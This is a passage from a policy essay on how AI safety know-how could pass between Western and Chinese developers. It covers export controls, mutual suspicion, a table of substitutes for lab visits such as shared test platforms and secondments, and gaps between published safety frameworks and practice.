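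In a famous precedent from the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. The early locks were simple enough to explain explicitly without revealing anything about the weapons, so this case, too, provides little evidence about safety skills that people can only learn by practising on a dangerous system.

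Some work avoids this problem. Bucknall and colleagues suggest evaluations of false or biased content, which involve few secrets, and tests in many languages, for which each side needs the other's speakers. Verification is also promising because the field is so young that nobody has established know-how to protect, and two teams that developed methods together would both learn the unwritten parts.

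Governments also want contact because it reveals information about the other side. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue talks offer Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this argument too, and it gives them a reason to send people who know little about the details, which would defeat the purpose of a technical exchange.

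Legal rules also make contact harder. Before working with a colleague in a rival country, Western academics may have to check sanctions lists and the US list of export-controlled goods and software, and consider whether the colleague has military links. By late October 2026 China had new controls on AI exports, although Concordia AI wrote in *AI Safety in China* that it does not expect them to end open-weight releases. A paper goes through such checks once, before publication, but speakers in a conversation have to judge every answer on the spot, and a cautious employee will say less than the rules allow.

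Suspicion makes what people do say less useful. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes talks held amid accusations of AI theft. The Glasgow physicists came to trust the Russians by spending days with them in the laboratory, and it is hard to see how engineers who are not allowed to show each other a screen could do the same.

### Substitutes for a visit

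Several arrangements could pass on part of what a visit would. The table lists them roughly in order of how much they could convey, along with the parts of safety practice each could supply.

| Substitute | Red teaming | Evaluation | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released test code and logs | Past attacks and the model's replies, including failed attempts if the authors keep them | Settings, scoring faults, the verdict on each case | Little, unless developers also publish records of release decisions |
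| Shared testing platform | Packaged attacks that need no skilled attacker | One set-up, so that scores are comparable | A common set of results to argue about |
| Third-party evaluator serving both sides | A sense of which odd replies matter, gained from many models | Experience with unfamiliar models and graders | How other companies treat doubtful results, in general terms |
| Remote working group | Answers to questions about particular transcripts | Agreement on borderline cases | The reasons behind a threshold |
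| Secondment | Habits that nobody has noticed, and how long to keep trying | When to stop improving a prompt | Who can stop a release, and how staff object |

The entries are inferred from the earlier evidence on lasers, hospitals and joint tests, because nobody has compared these channels between the West and China. The order would also depend on the skill. For example, logs are more useful than a secondment for finding a wrong token limit.

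Released code is the only one of the five that already moves freely between Western and Chinese developers, as Shanghai's citation of Inspect shows. For tests that are too sensitive to release, Bucknall and colleagues mention early work on secure environments in which one party can run another's test without seeing the questions. A Chinese developer could then get a score on a Western biology test, but it would learn almost nothing about designing one, because the secrecy that makes the arrangement acceptable would also keep it from studying the questions.

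A shared platform needs a neutral owner. At WAIC several people told Graylin, unprompted, that they would like an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. One conference session proposed test suites that each country would recognise and a common way of classifying incidents. The precedent for this proposal was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which American and Soviet negotiators reached while expecting to remain adversaries. Graylin thinks a jointly recognised test suite would be worth having even if the two countries did not trust each other. He reports that the Chinese participants doubted the United States would honour agreements.

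Concordia AI comes closest to being an evaluator that serves both sides. It has written frameworks with Chinese developers, run tests for Shanghai AI Laboratory, organised workshops with Western researchers, and built a platform that monitors the risks of leading models. Because it has run tests itself, it is better placed to pass on tacit knowledge than the go-betweens in Collins's laser study. But it has never had to decide whether to release its own model, and it helps write policies for companies that its platform may rate. No Western developer has announced that it gives Concordia AI the kind of access METR has.

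Remote working groups look like the most useful step that is still politically possible. The best first topic would probably be borderline answers in Chinese and English, because each side needs the other's judgment and neither has to reveal an attack. If ten people marked the same 200 answers separately and then discussed their disagreements, they would soon find out whether one group had missed something or the two groups weighed the harm differently.

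Journals already provide a limited form of this contact. Tse and colleagues cite DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model, which was peer-reviewed at *Nature*, as an example of good documentation. Reviewers can ask for details that the authors left out because they seemed too obvious. The exchange is slow and happens only once per paper, but it crosses borders without requiring anyone to travel.

Secondments would convey the most tacit knowledge, but they are the form of contact companies are least likely to allow. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's report because it might help other developers, although METR is not a competitor. A Chinese and an American tester could more plausibly spend a few months together at a university or a third country's institute, working on an open-weight model. They would learn how each other tests, but not how either one's company makes release decisions.

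### Practice behind the documents

A published framework does not show how a company behaves. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance was patchy worldwide. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies. One is from South Korea and one is from the United Arab Emirates, but none are from China. The list omits Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, perhaps because that framework advises developers in general, while each listed policy binds a single company. The open-weight framework is also written as advice, although Z.AI helped to write it.

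Lack of know-how is probably not the main reason. Graylin's contacts told him that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules, and that regulators care mostly about information security and the content of answers. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and has more often referred to social stability than to losing control of AI. A company that tests carefully for politically sensitive answers but barely tests for deception may have different priorities, as many of the English intensive care units did when they adopted Michigan's programme half-heartedly. Teaching such a company how to test for deception would not change its priorities.

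This may be changing. Triolo found the discussion of safety at WAIC much more developed than a year earlier, and Concordia AI's newsletter reports a new safety department at ByteDance. Concordia AI's survey of Chinese safety papers found more attention to risks such as power-seeking and chemical or biological misuse, and less work on interpreting the inner workings of advanced models. Western interpretability researchers publish a great deal, often with code, so the shortage of Chinese papers on the subject does not by itself show a lack of contact. It could equally reflect funding or what Chinese universities reward.

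Several people at WAIC offered another explanation, that American chip controls leave Chinese developers too little computing power for thorough testing. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and a company short of chips still decides how much of its computing power to use for testing. But if they are even partly right, better papers and more visits would not close the part of the gap that the shortage causes.

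The effect of contact is very hard to isolate. Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese organisation with the most published safety testing, also trains its own models, has state support, works with Concordia AI and takes part in international dialogues. Any one of these could explain its lead over other Chinese developers. A convincing comparison would need two similar companies that read the same papers, with only one able to question the authors as well, and no such pair is known.

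A smaller comparison is possible now, since Concordia AI and Z.AI presumably still have the drafts of the open-weight framework from before and after the Paris and Shanghai workshops. If they published both and noted who suggested each change, readers could see whether talking to Western researchers corrected a misunderstanding that the papers had left in place or mainly added citations.
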